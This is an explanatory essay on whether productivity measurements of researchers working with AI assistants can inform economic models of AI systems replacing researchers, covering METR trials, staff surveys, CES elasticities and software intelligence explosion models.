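# Human-with-AI productivity data and the modeling of AI systems that replace researchers

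## What separates an AI that assists researchers from one that replaces them?

AI systems now do a good part of AI research and development, the work of designing, training and testing new AI models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code that staff were adding to its codebase as of May 2026.

People study AI's effect on research in two ways. Some use trials, surveys and company records to measure how much more researchers and engineers get done with AI than without it. Others use mathematical models to estimate how fast AI would improve if AI systems did the research. Whether a number from the measurements can validly be used in the models depends on what "assists" and "replaces" mean, and economists use several ideas here that are easy to confuse.

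### The same job with and without an engineer

Take a job that every AI lab has: a script that trains a model runs too slowly, and somebody wants it faster.

In one arrangement, an engineer works with a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and edits code by itself. The engineer decides what to try, the agent makes the changes, and the engineer checks how fast the code runs before deciding what to try next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested almost exactly this arrangement in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a fine-tuning script (one that trains an existing model further). METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8.

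An AI that replaces researchers runs experiments without a person working alongside it. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats the process. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it run 4 times faster. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried something similar on a small language model. He left an agent running for two days, and it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Applied to a somewhat larger model, these improvements sped up training by 11%.

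The 52 and the 1.8 are on different scales because the 52 measures how fast the code runs and the 1.8 measures how fast the person works.

When an engineer works with an AI agent, the natural measure is the ratio of the human hours needed to reach the same result under two conditions. Because both numbers are a person's hours, the ratio cannot show how far the agent would have got alone. METR's figure also compares a newer AI with an older one. A comparison with no AI requires people who are willing to work without it, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) found in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers are unwilling to do so.

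A productivity ratio stops making sense once the engineer is gone, because there are almost no human hours to divide by. Evaluators can instead measure how good the agent's result is, how long it takes, what the compute costs, and which jobs the agent can finish. Anthropic reports all of this for a harder case, an open problem in AI safety about whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of compute, or a little over $22 per agent-hour. The agents worked without an assigned person only after people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

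The engineer with an agent is an example of *augmentation*, in which a person does the work with AI help. The unattended agent is an example of *substitution*, in which an AI system does work that a researcher would have done, without taking the researcher's time.

Whether an AI assists or replaces researchers depends on how finely the work is divided. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ask for clarification, checking or revision. ChatGPT was plainly assisting them at the level of the project, but it may have been replacing them on a fair share of the individual requests they didn't follow up on. They could also have checked those answers without sending another message.

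A person's presence does not prove that the person is necessary, either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines research as "automatable" once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at equal cost. The paper points out that labs might keep employing people after that, because new methods spread slowly or regulation requires it. Data from such a lab would look like augmentation even though AI could replace the researchers.

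### How labor and compute combine

To get from hours saved to research done, economists use a *research production function*, a formula that gives research output from its inputs. For AI research the usual inputs are *cognitive labor*, L, which is the thinking, coding and deciding that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it, and *research compute*, K, the computing power that a lab spends on experiments (as distinct from final training runs and from serving customers). The most common formula is the constant elasticity of substitution function, or CES:

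Y = [a·L^ρ + (1−a)·K^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Here Y is research output and a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on labor. The interesting parameter is σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimizing lab will raise its ratio of compute to labor by σ percent. "Constant" means that σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs.

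At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, so extra labor without extra compute adds nothing. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, compares such inputs to left and right shoes. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = L^a·K^(1−a), in which every doubling of labor multiplies output by the same factor. As σ grows very large, the inputs become interchangeable at a fixed rate, and output becomes a weighted sum of the two. Economists call inputs *complements* when σ is below 1 and *substitutes* when it is above 1.

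Suppose a lab starts with L = 1, K = 1 and a = 0.5, so Y = 1. Labor then increases while compute stays fixed.

| σ | ρ | Output when L doubles | Output when L rises 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | −1 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | 1.41 | 31.6 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 0.5 | 1.46 | 266 |

After a doubling, the three labs are within 10% of each other, so telling them apart would require a very precise study. After a thousandfold increase, the last lab does more than 130 times as much research as the first. When σ is below 1, research cannot exceed a ceiling, however much labor is added. With these starting values the ceiling is (1−a)^(1/ρ), which is exactly 2 in the first row.

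People assisted by AI are usually faster by small multiples, while models of replacement involve enormous numbers of AI workers, so it is awkward to use data on the first to model the second. Tom Davidson makes a similar complaint in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* about estimates from the wider economy. These often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, and forecasters then extrapolate them over several orders of magnitude.

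### Three elasticities that share a letter

The CES formula works for any pair of inputs. Writers on AI research apply it to at least three pairs and tend to use the same symbol, σ, for each.

One relevant measure is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, such as writing code and judging results. Kwa uses it to ask how much more research a person gets done when AI speeds up only the coding. If coding and judging are complements, judging soon limits progress, and the researcher spends less time coding. If they are substitutes, the researcher spends more time coding, because more code can make up for less judgment.

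*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) sets this elasticity at 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The figure comes from a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI. Such models base their task elasticities on how capital and labor substitute for each other across the economy, so 0.61 is a reasonable guess, but it is not based on observations of AI research.

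Another elasticity, between cognitive labor and research compute, measures how easily more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Up to a point it surely can, since a careful researcher designs better experiments and runs small ones before large ones. Skeptics answer that somebody eventually has to test the idea, which takes compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle this with data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted all research compute, which would make the inputs strong substitutes. When they instead counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make the inputs perfect complements, like left and right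 shoes. They do not claim to know which estimate is right, because they had only 27 observations and the compute figures involved a good deal of guesswork.

Replacement depends on the remaining elasticity, the one between human labor and AI labor. Whitfill and Wu do not estimate it. They suppose that an AI can perfectly replace a human researcher, and add the number of running copies to the human headcount to get L. Removing every human would then reduce L only as much as removing the same number of AI copies.

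Tadepalli makes a less drastic assumption, that AI labor adds to human labor on tasks AI can do and contributes nothing on all others. If AI can code but cannot judge results, a unit of AI labor fully replaces a unit of human labor within coding. But across the whole project the two are complements, because the people have all moved to judging, which is now scarce. The elasticity between people and AI therefore equals the elasticity between tasks, 0.61.

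That equality holds only while the share of tasks that AI can do is smaller than AI's share of the total labor supply. Past that point, there is too little AI labor to cover every task it could do, so people go back to helping with the automatable tasks, and a unit of AI labor is worth the same as a unit of human labor. In this model, the same AI can therefore be a complement to researchers or a perfect substitute for them, depending on how much of it the lab can run.

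The word "compute" adds to the confusion because AI labor also runs on chips. Tadepalli uses it only for *inference compute*, the compute needed to run a trained model, and the paper explicitly leaves aside whether a shortage of compute for experiments could hold research back. Cunningham and colleagues treat human labor, experimental compute and inference compute as separate inputs, any of which could become the bottleneck. This seems safer, because otherwise "labor and compute are complements" can mean either that research requires people or that it requires experiments, and those are very different claims about a world with plenty of AI researchers.

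### An assistant can still cost people their work

*Substitution* and *substitutes* belong to two different distinctions. Augmentation and substitution describe whether a piece of work is done with a person or without one, while complements and substitutes describe how easily one input makes up for a shortage of another. Knowing how a tool is classified under one distinction is therefore not enough to classify it under the other.

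A tool that only assists people can still reduce the demand for their labor. The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which classifies work tasks by how technology affects them, counts assistance as augmentation only if it reduces human labor input on a nontrivial share of the task, "even if a human remains central overall".

Suppose a lab has ten engineers who speed up training scripts, and a new assistant doubles each engineer's output. If the lab wants the same amount of this work as before, it needs only five engineers. If the lower cost leads the lab to want three times as much, it needs fifteen, even though the assistant is the same. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) says the second outcome requires demand for the work to respond strongly to its price and technology to be a poor substitute for the people who do it.

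*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market with AI workers and shows that unemployment can depend heavily on how demand responds to lower prices. When demand responded only weakly (an elasticity of 1.5), unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 and 0.3 points at elasticities of 4 and 8. AI ended up doing about a third of the work in every case. This is only a simulation, but it suggests that job losses shouldn't be inferred from the share of work that AI does.

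Conversely, an agent that codes without supervision clearly substitutes for human labor in coding, but it can increase a lab's need for people to judge the results if coding and judging are complements.

Productivity figures do not help much in distinguishing an AI that assists researchers from one that replaces them. In the economic model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises output per worker at every value of the elasticity between labor and AI, but wages rise only if the two are complements. Someone who looked only at output per worker could not tell whether workers were becoming more or less valuable.

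### One ratio and several unknowns

Studies of people assisted by AI report something close to output per worker. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Either figure is a single ratio describing work that people were still involved in.

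A model of AI that replaces researchers needs the share of research tasks that AI can do without human time and the amount of AI labor that a given amount of compute supplies. It must also account for how both change as AI improves, and it needs the elasticities between tasks and between labor and compute.

Cunningham and colleagues' model requires an estimate of the extra research effort that comes from one more unit of AI capability. They acknowledge that the measured effect of AI on researchers' productivity is a different quantity, but they use it because they have nothing better. On their rough calculation, AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or compute if each added unit of capability raised research productivity by at least 15%. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers imply about 9%. The value of this comparison depends on whether a ratio measured on people using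 AI can determine, or at least limit, any of the numbers that describe AI working without them.

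## What do studies of people working with AI measure?

Most studies of people working with AI report a single multiple, called a speed-up, a productivity gain or an "uplift". Some researchers divide the hours a task takes without AI by the hours it takes with AI. Others compare the value of a month's work with what that work would have been worth without AI. Often nobody has observed the work without AI, so a person or a language model guesses its time or value. The multiples from these methods can differ severalfold for the same people in the same week, and they belong in different places in a production function.

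### The same tasks with and without AI

The cleanest comparison is now a piece of history, because it tested the AI tools of early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real jobs that their projects needed, such as bugs to fix, which took about two hours each. For each job, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI. The measured effect was

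S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1

and it came out at +19%, which means that people took longer with AI. Beforehand they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

The study's design has held up better than its estimate of the slowdown, which got most of the attention. The developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, so AI couldn't change what counted as a task. Earlier field studies had found gains of 14% to 51% by counting lines of code, saved changes or pull requests (proposed changes that another programmer reviews), all of which can increase without anybody getting more done.

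Anyone estimating the coding speed-up in the trial from lines of code alone would have reported a large gain, even though the AI tools slowed developers down. Kwa found that the ten developers who finished tasks in both conditions wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. His central figure, which he calls sketchy, is 1.83. If that held for everyone, the developers wrote about 50% more lines per hour with AI while completing 16% fewer tasks per hour.

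In a production function, S describes how much labor a fixed piece of output requires. On mature software that the programmer already knew well, an hour of work with AI accomplished as much as 1/1.19, or about 0.84, of an hour without it. The trial cannot show how easily one kind of task substitutes for another, because the developers could not swap tasks after random assignment. Research compute was not a factor in the trial.

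METR started a successor study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut completion time by 18% for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include an effect of zero.

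METR doesn't trust these estimates, mainly because the study was missing certain developers and tasks. Developers had become less willing to work without AI, and some didn't join because the study would have required it for half of their tasks. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. One said they avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The study thus lost the developers who expected the most from AI and the tasks on which they expected it to help most. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

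Some of this was already happening in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI, and large, open-ended tasks that were hard to describe neatly.

To estimate how much the missing tasks could matter, TFD (2026) reanalyzed the successor study's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save them at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with these larger gains, which raised the overall speed-up to about 20%. This method cannot correct for missing tasks unlike any in the sample, such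 as a task that shrinks from 20 hours to two.

Running several agents at once caused a separate problem. Suppose a developer starts an agent on one bug, works on another while waiting, and finishes both in an hour. If each bug would have taken an hour by hand, and the developer records an hour for each, the trial shows no speed-up, although the developer has done twice as much. METR considered this less damaging than the missing tasks, but it gets worse as people hand more work to agents, because recording the time spent on each task works only if a person does one task at a time.

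### Why saved time overstates the gain

Researchers can estimate how much AI speeds up developers from records of past work, without asking anyone to give up AI. In February 2026, METR published an analysis of 5,305 transcripts that seven of its staff members produced in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful output without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member spent, counting each ten-minute window in which the person typed at least one message. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

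METR treats these numbers as a soft upper bound on the true gain. The language model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the ones staff made for 34 of the transcripts, but they tended to be too high. The transcripts also leave out everything people did without Claude Code. Somebody who spends four hours coding with AI at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings at normal speed does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, so their speedup for the whole day is 2.5 rather than 4.

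The staff member with the highest ratio also kept the most agents running, an average of 2.3 at a time, not counting subagents. The others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. An agent that works for an hour after a single message adds ten minutes to the person's time and may add a day to the estimate of how long the work would have taken by hand. The ratio therefore reflects both people working faster and agents working partly alone, and it cannot be split into a coding speed-up (g) and a share of work automated by AI (f).

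Estimates of saved time can also overstate AI's benefit because people use AI for tasks they would not have spent the time to do without it. METR looked at eight pull requests by one staff member and found that 3.5 of them were work this person would not have done without AI. That work made up about 47% of the hours AI had supposedly saved.

METR (2026) distinguishes three gains that a worker might report, and Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the mathematics. Let t₀ and t₁ be the hours that a task takes before and after AI arrives. Let x₀ and x₁ be how many of each task the person chooses to do, and let u(x) be the value of a day's tasks. Adding up over all tasks,

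- uplift on old tasks = Σt₀x₀ / Σt₁x₀
- uplift on new tasks = Σt₀x₁ / Σt₁x₁
- uplift in value = u(x₁) / u(x₀)

The uplift in value lies between the other two. If AI lets someone finish the old day's tasks in half the time, they could do twice as many of each in a day, which would double the day's value. If they choose a different mix, it must be at least as good, so the uplift in value is at least 2. If the new day's tasks would take three days without AI, the person could have done a third of each in one day before AI. They preferred the old mix, so the old day must have been worth at least a third of the new one, and the uplift in value is at most 3.

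The argument assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. It also assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and choose accordingly. The 2025 trial is a good reason to doubt that they know this.

In METR's example, an engineer has eight hours to write documents and pull requests, and uses AI only for the pull requests. The value of the day is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, which is the Cobb-Douglas case.

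| AI's effect on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster (1 hour to ½ hour) | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 5 times faster (5 hours to 1 hour) | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |

The three measures agree if the tasks are useful only in fixed proportions (σ = 0), because then the engineer never changes the mix of tasks. In this example, they differ more as AI speeds up one task more than the other, so saved time becomes a less accurate measure of value as AI improves.

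The uplift on new tasks can exceed the uplift in value by any factor when people do a lot of something they hardly did before. Cunningham and Whitfill call this a "Cadillac task". One of them began building personal apps with Claude Code once it could produce a working app in one go. An app that would once have taken months now takes minutes, which feels like an enormous gain in productivity. But he had built almost no such apps before, so they can't have been worth months of work to him.

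These tasks still have some value. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as building a tool that maps how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and reasons that people would not spend even an AI-assisted hour on them if ordinary work were a better use of that hour. Most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speed-up on such tasks, so work that would take an hour by hand must be at least 1/25 as valuable as an hour spent on the core code they would otherwise write.

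### Asking people about value

METR tried to measure value directly in a survey of 349 technical workers, which it ran from February to April 2026 and published in May. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked one question about speed, which was how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. It asked three about value: how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI a team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI.

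The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the question. METR had expected an even larger gap, and gave an example of how easily a high speed figure can arise. A researcher spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't help with the rest of the work. The speed-up for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if the website has little value.

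The value questions come closer to measuring what goes into a production function, since they cover output per worker after people have rearranged their work. The question about months corresponds roughly to researcher uplift, but for one person instead of a whole lab. The question about copies corresponds to parallel uplift. METR expected the copies answers to be higher, because several people have to divide up the work and coordinate, but it did not clearly find this. Respondents may not have distinguished between the two ideas.

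Respondents may also have overestimated their gains. METR's employees, who know about the gap between what participants believed and what was measured in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could check the public output of two of them, and is confident that both overstated their gains. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may lean towards people with strong views on AI.

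### One lab, four uplifts

In April 2026 Anthropic included its staff's estimate of a fourfold productivity gain in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing the model's tests and risks. Ryan Greenblatt complained in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that nobody outside the company could tell what this meant. He listed four things that people may have in mind:

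- *Serial labor acceleration*, or researcher uplift: how many times faster would everyone have to work, without AI, for the company to be equally well off?
- *Parallel labor acceleration*, or parallel uplift: how many times more staff of the same quality would it need, without AI?
- *Current work acceleration*: how many times longer would last week's work have taken without AI?
- *Fraction of work done by AI*, for example the share of code that AI writes.

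In a hypothetical lab without AI, each researcher spends four hours a day coding and four hours judging what to try and what the results mean. AI then makes coding four times faster but doesn't help with judging. The value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the amount of coding and the amount of judging done, so researchers do best to keep dividing their time equally. Each day they now do as much coding as used to take 16 hours, and the same four hours of judging.

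The value of their day goes from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(16 × 4) = 8. Without AI, they would have to do everything twice as fast to match that, so the serial figure is 2. Their current work would take 20 hours by hand instead of eight, so its acceleration is 2.5. The parallel figure depends on how well extra people can share the work. If a lab with four times the staff gets only twice as much done, because people duplicate work and wait for each other, the figure is 4.

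The fraction of work done by AI depends on how it is measured. Suppose AI types 90% of the code for a project and saves 12 of the 20 hours the project would otherwise take. The fraction is 90% if it measures code typed and 60% if it measures hours saved. But the automated share (f) counts only work that AI does without human time, so it is zero if a researcher steers and checks every piece of code.

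A lab like this could truthfully advertise a 4x uplift or 90% automation, but a forecaster who entered either figure in a model as researcher uplift would be badly wrong. In a production function, the serial figure of 2 multiplies the speed of labor, while the figure of 4 multiplies headcount. Converting between them requires knowing how much more useful a faster researcher is than an additional one. Greenblatt thinks fractions, such as 90% automation, are even harder to convert. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's latest figure, which is also a fraction and depends on what Anthropic means by "leads".

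### What staff surveys can support

In an earlier survey, Anthropic employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive as a result. The answers about Mythos Preview varied widely, and the system card's figure of 4 is their geometric mean. Anthropic said this figure fitted its own experience of the model. It also said that a gain on individual tasks doesn't speed up research by the same factor, partly because testing promising ideas takes compute.

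The system card does not give the wording of the question. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys estimate how long their current tasks would take without AI, which measures the uplift on new tasks. If so, and if their estimates are correct, the figure of 4 is an upper bound on the gain in value.

Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that Anthropic's serial labor acceleration was about 1.55. He tentatively said that a true value of 4 would move his median forecast for AI that automates coding from four years away to about 1.3 years. People at Anthropic had more direct experience of the model than he did, but experience didn't stop participants in the 2025 trial from misjudging how AI affected their speed. Similarly, when Anthropic investigated early staff reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, it found that the contributions were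 real but smaller than people had first thought, or of a different kind. Some apparent discoveries turned out to be reliable execution of a plan that a human had specified.

Survey results also depend on how a company words its questions and answer options. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. Unusually, the crucial question asked about substitution, specifically whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest probability employees could choose was "<50% chance". Employees who put the probability at 1% therefore had to give the same answer as those who put it at 45%.

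The survey's opening line told employees that their answers would help decide whether to rule out a dangerous level of capability, and a heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". Five people gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests of the model and months of public use rather than the survey.

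Staff surveys are decent evidence that people find a model useful, and probably that they find it more useful than the last one if the question stays the same. They are poor evidence for the size of the gain, and an outsider's guess isn't necessarily better. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR combined staff interviews and surveys with internal data on models, staffing and compute, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and reports METR's tentative view that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is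 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR had access to far more evidence than any survey contains, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The figure compares the pace of AI progress in two periods. That pace depends on compute as well as labor, so the figure does not measure researcher uplift and belongs in a different part of the models.

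### The person in every ratio

In all the studies of individual workers, a person takes part in the work. Developers in the two trials chose which tasks to submit, and the METR staff chose which ones to give to Claude Code. METR set the task itself in its later pilot with Fable 5, but it still counted active human hours. People also checked what the AI produced. In the 2025 trial, another programmer usually reviewed the finished code as well, and in the transcript study, any output that the user rejected received no credit.

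This checking takes time, which limits how many agents a person can usefully run. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Employees who did nothing but check that work would have ten minutes for each hour of it. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical staff half of their working week. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck, and employees now spend time building tools to monitor their agents.

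If a lab removed the people, it could run as many agents as its chips allowed, and the agents might get far more done than any measure of output per human hour would suggest. They might also get less done, because nobody would choose suitable tasks or throw out bad work before it counted. None of these studies varied how much supervision the agents received, so their data cannot show which effect would be larger.

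## How do models of AI research represent AI that replaces researchers?

Studies of assisted workers don't show how much work AI would do unsupervised, so anyone who models AI research has to assume an answer. The assumption is usually in the equation that combines human labor and AI labor into cognitive labor, L. Modelers write this equation in three main ways. All three can fit the same measured uplift, but their predictions differ as soon as the amount of AI grows or humans are removed.

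### Three ways to add AI to a lab

Let H be the labor of the human researchers and A the labor of the AI systems, both in units of one researcher working without AI.

The simplest option is to count AI as extra workers:

L = H + A

Whitfill and Wu assume that a unit of AI labor is worth the same whether the lab has a thousand researchers or none.

AI can also enter as a multiplier on what each person does:

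L = m·H

This is a natural way to describe a tool, since a tool without a user produces nothing.

Task-based models instead divide research into many tasks and track f, the share of them that AI does without human time. Once AI has taken over that share, the same people have only 1 − f of the tasks left, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labor as before. If research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, and AI always keeps up on its own tasks, then

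L = H/(1 − f)

Kwa uses this formula in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The general idea is older and comes from economics. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treated production as a range of tasks, and automation as machines taking over more of them. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to the production of new ideas, where the tasks that machines can't do may limit progress.

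Suppose a lab's 100 researchers do as much research with AI as 150 would without it, so the lab's uplift is 1.5. The table shows what each formula implies about this lab, with all labor measured relative to the original 100 researchers.

| How AI enters | What an uplift of 1.5 means | Labor with ten times as much AI | Labor with the people removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra workers: L = H + A | AI equals 50 researchers | 6 | 0.5 |
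| Multiplier: L = m·H | m is 1.5 | No answer without a rule for m | 0 |
| Automated share, fixed proportions: L = H/(1 − f) | AI does one third of the tasks | 1.5 | 0 |

If a lab has 100 people and its AI amounts to 50 extra workers, ten times as much AI amounts to 500, which brings the total to six times the original staff. In the task-based version, the 100 people do two thirds of the tasks, and more AI goes only to the third that AI already does. If the people leave, two thirds of the tasks go undone and the lab produces nothing.

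A measured figure of 1.5 is therefore consistent with an AI that could do half of the original lab's work alone and with one that couldn't finish a single project. A more precise measurement wouldn't distinguish between these cases. If the true figure were 1.52, the extra-workers formula would give 0.52 for a lab with no researchers, and the other two formulas would still give zero.

"Ten times as much AI" here means ten times as many copies of the same system. A better system might do new tasks, and if that raised f from one third to 0.9, the task-based formula would give ten times the original labor. A forecaster who counts AI as extra workers therefore mainly needs to know how many copies a lab can run, while one who uses the task-based formula needs to know how quickly AI learns the remaining tasks.

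The task-based arithmetic also appears in debates about the whole economy. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, report a calculation by Charles Jones that treats tasks as "weak links", where the worst-performing ones hold back output. Cognitive labor accounts for roughly a third of GDP, and Jones calculates that automating all of it with unlimited AI would raise output by only 50%.

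### A model that keeps the scientists

The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl study AI as a tool that augments scientists. In their model, the amount of new knowledge is the product of the existing stock of knowledge, the number of scientists and a productivity term. The productivity term is the product of four numbers, which describe how well a research team generates questions, generates ideas, designs things to test and tests them. AI can raise any of the four, mainly by helping scientists search through enormous numbers of possible combinations.

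This is the multiplier formula with m specified in more detail. If AI doubles a team's productivity at generating ideas and changes nothing else, the team produces twice as much knowledge. A team with no scientists produces no knowledge, however good the AI is.

Agrawal and colleagues also give a rule for how m changes, which the bare multiplier lacks. In their adaptation of Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, the gain from better AI depends on how many scientists are experts in using it. A lab could then get more from the same AI by training its staff to use it, which would make no sense if AI were just extra workers.

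They keep people in the model because they think research needs judgment, by which they mean roughly the ability to see what matters, practically and ethically, about how things are or could be. They expect judgment to stay hard for AI for about ten years, especially where data are sparse. They don't rule out that AI will eventually have it, and they accept that AI may already replace scientists on some tasks.

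Studies of assisted workers suit this kind of model well, because they are meant to measure something close to m. But the model can't be evidence that people will remain necessary, because Agrawal and colleagues assume that they will.

### A model that starts after the researchers have gone

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* in 2025. The paper starts with AI that can substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company, and examines what happens to AI progress from then on if the amount of computer hardware stays constant.

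In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulate this scenario. For concreteness, they suppose that AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They also assume that the company never pauses for people to understand the results, check that the new systems are safe or assess legal risks.

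Let S be the quality of AI software, C the compute for experiments and R the resulting research input. Leaving out constants that only set the units, the model is

- growth of S = R^λ · S^(1−β)
- R = L^α · C^(1−α)
- L = d·S

The exponent λ accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel, and β accounts for how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. The exponent α sets how much additional cognitive labor contributes to research.

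The formula L = d·S replaces the three formulas above. H drops out because AI is now assumed to do all the research, and AI labor grows in proportion to the quality of AI software. For example, if new software lets a model do the same work with half the compute, a lab can run twice as many copies on the same chips.

Better software therefore creates more labor, which creates better software. This loop speeds up if r = λα/β is above 1, because each doubling of software quality takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. For example, if λα is 0.3 and β is 0.25, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r is also 1.2, but their range is 0.4 to 3.6, so they put the probability that progress accelerates at only about 60%.

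None of these parameters comes from measuring how much AI helps people. To estimate the speed-up when AI systems first start work as researchers, Davidson and Houlden use surveys of AI researchers, a list of things such AI could do and a simple Cobb-Douglas calculation. Their range is 2 to 32 times the 2020–2024 pace of software progress, with a median of 8.

The estimate of r uses human data. Forethought compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers in the field has grown. Davidson and Houlden start from evidence of this kind and adjust it for compute bottlenecks and for AI becoming smarter over time. Applying the result to AI assumes that additional AI labor advances software in much the same way as additional human labor did. This assumption seems a reasonable starting point, but it concerns the returns to having more researchers, so evidence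 that an assisted engineer works 1.5 times as fast would neither support nor undermine it.

### From 20% of tasks to all of them

A forecast of when AI will replace researchers has to cover the period before then, when AI does part of the work and people do the rest. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) was an early attempt to do this. The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, summarizes Davidson's model in its *AI Futures Model* (2025).

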